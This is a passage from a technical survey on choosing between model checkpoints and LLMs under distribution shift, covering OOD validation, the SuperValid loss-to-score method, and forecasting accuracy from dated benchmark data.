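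The rules differed by only 0.7 points, while all of them fell 9 or 10 points short of the best checkpoint. Some of that gap is due to luck, because the best checkpoint was chosen by its score on the test set. The OOD rule was also at a disadvantage because it relied on a single combination of properties, and results varied greatly with the combination. On a dataset of car pictures, one standard network averaged 68% accuracy on the omitted combination, with a standard error of 10 points, compared with 96% and 0.3 points on the ID data. A validation set with many omitted combinations might have worked better.

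*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) describes another option for this kind of task, validating on only the harder examples from the training distribution. This uses no test data, but it assumes that a model that does well on difficult familiar cases will also do well on new combinations. The paper also considers adding examples from the test distribution to the validation set, which is a form of test-domain validation.

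### SuperValid

Developers of large language models have to choose between versions long before anyone can use them, and often watch the loss on held-out training text, which measures how badly the model predicts each next word. This loss is hard to compare between models trained on different mixtures of data. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, propose measuring the loss on specially written text that differs from the training data. They produce it in four steps:

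1. A language model extracts the concepts and reasoning patterns behind existing benchmark questions.
2. A search program finds related passages in FineWeb, a large collection of web text.
3. A second language model removes passages that are only weakly related.
4. A language model rewrites the rest into new explanations, questions and solutions at several levels of difficulty.

The result is 86,102 texts in six areas, such as general knowledge, code generation and two levels of mathematics, based on 16 benchmarks. Sun and colleagues then fit a curve that predicts a model's average benchmark score in an area from its loss L on the texts:

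score = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + exp(α(L − β))).

Here γ is the score from guessing, and α and β set the steepness and position of the curve. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the average squared error was 0.00151, a typical error of about 3.9 percentage points.

In one experiment, a model was trained on a trillion tokens and then on another trillion with a larger share of machine-written text. The loss on held-out training text jumped when the data changed, and its relation to benchmark scores changed too. The loss on the SuperValid texts kept nearly the same relation to the scores throughout. The rewriting also reduced the error. For general knowledge, the typical error was 2.6 points with the full procedure, 4.8 with the retrieved passages alone and 8.5 with the benchmark questions and their answers.

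Sun and colleagues recommend the method for model selection, but their main experiments measure how well the curve fits, which is an easier task. If two models' predictions each have an independent error of 3.9 points, a model that is truly 2 points better will rank higher only about 64% of the time. Versions of a single model may have more similar errors, which would make them easier to rank.

The method's texts also start from the questions in the benchmarks it is meant to predict, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, so it could have the same gaps. A good SuperValid loss is evidence that a model will do well on tests of the same knowledge in another form, but much weaker evidence about an ability that none of the 16 benchmarks covers.

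### Evaluation as forecasting

A deployed model always faces shift over time, because people will use it on text written after its test data. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested how well a model's accuracy on examples from earlier years predicts its accuracy on examples from a later year. They used 19 open models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, and 12 datasets with dated examples, including patents, court decisions, medical articles and software vulnerabilities.

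| Prediction | Average error, next year (points) | Average error, next month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier periods | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Most recent period only | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2, a general forecasting model | 1.94 | 1.34 |

The usual benchmark score corresponds to the first row, since it pools examples of all ages. On LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems, using only the latest month's problems reduced the average error from 15.5 to 8.5 points.

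Pooling can also lead to the wrong choice of model. Thomas and colleagues compared models at assigning scientific papers to subject categories. Llama-3.1-70B had a higher pooled average than Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning in all 11 years they examined, but Qwen was better in ten of them. The older papers, on which Llama had been ahead, still dominated the average. Across all the datasets, the two better ways of predicting the next year's results roughly halved the share of choices that lowered accuracy by more than two points.

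This approach does not need the covariate shift assumption. Accuracy on the subject categories may change because scientists write about new topics or because the categories themselves change, and a forecast can follow the trend in either case. However, the approach needs fresh labelled examples and assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past. Old scores lose their value faster in some fields than in others. When Thomas and colleagues used past scores to choose between two ways of selecting pretraining data, five-year-old scores led to the right choice only 51% of the time on general web text, but remained about as useful as recent ones on medical and scientific articles.

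More accurate predictions did not always lead to better choices. For monthly data, relying on the latest month reduced the average error by 20% compared with pooling but picked the best model less often. Thomas and colleagues explain this by separating each error into a part shared by all the models and a part specific to one model. If the forecasts for two models are both 3 points too high, their order is still correct, but if one is 1 point too high and the other 1 point too low, the order can be wrong even though the errors are smaller. After they removed the shared part, the latest month was only 3% more accurate than the pooled average, while Chronos-2 was still 23% more accurate and improved the monthly choices.
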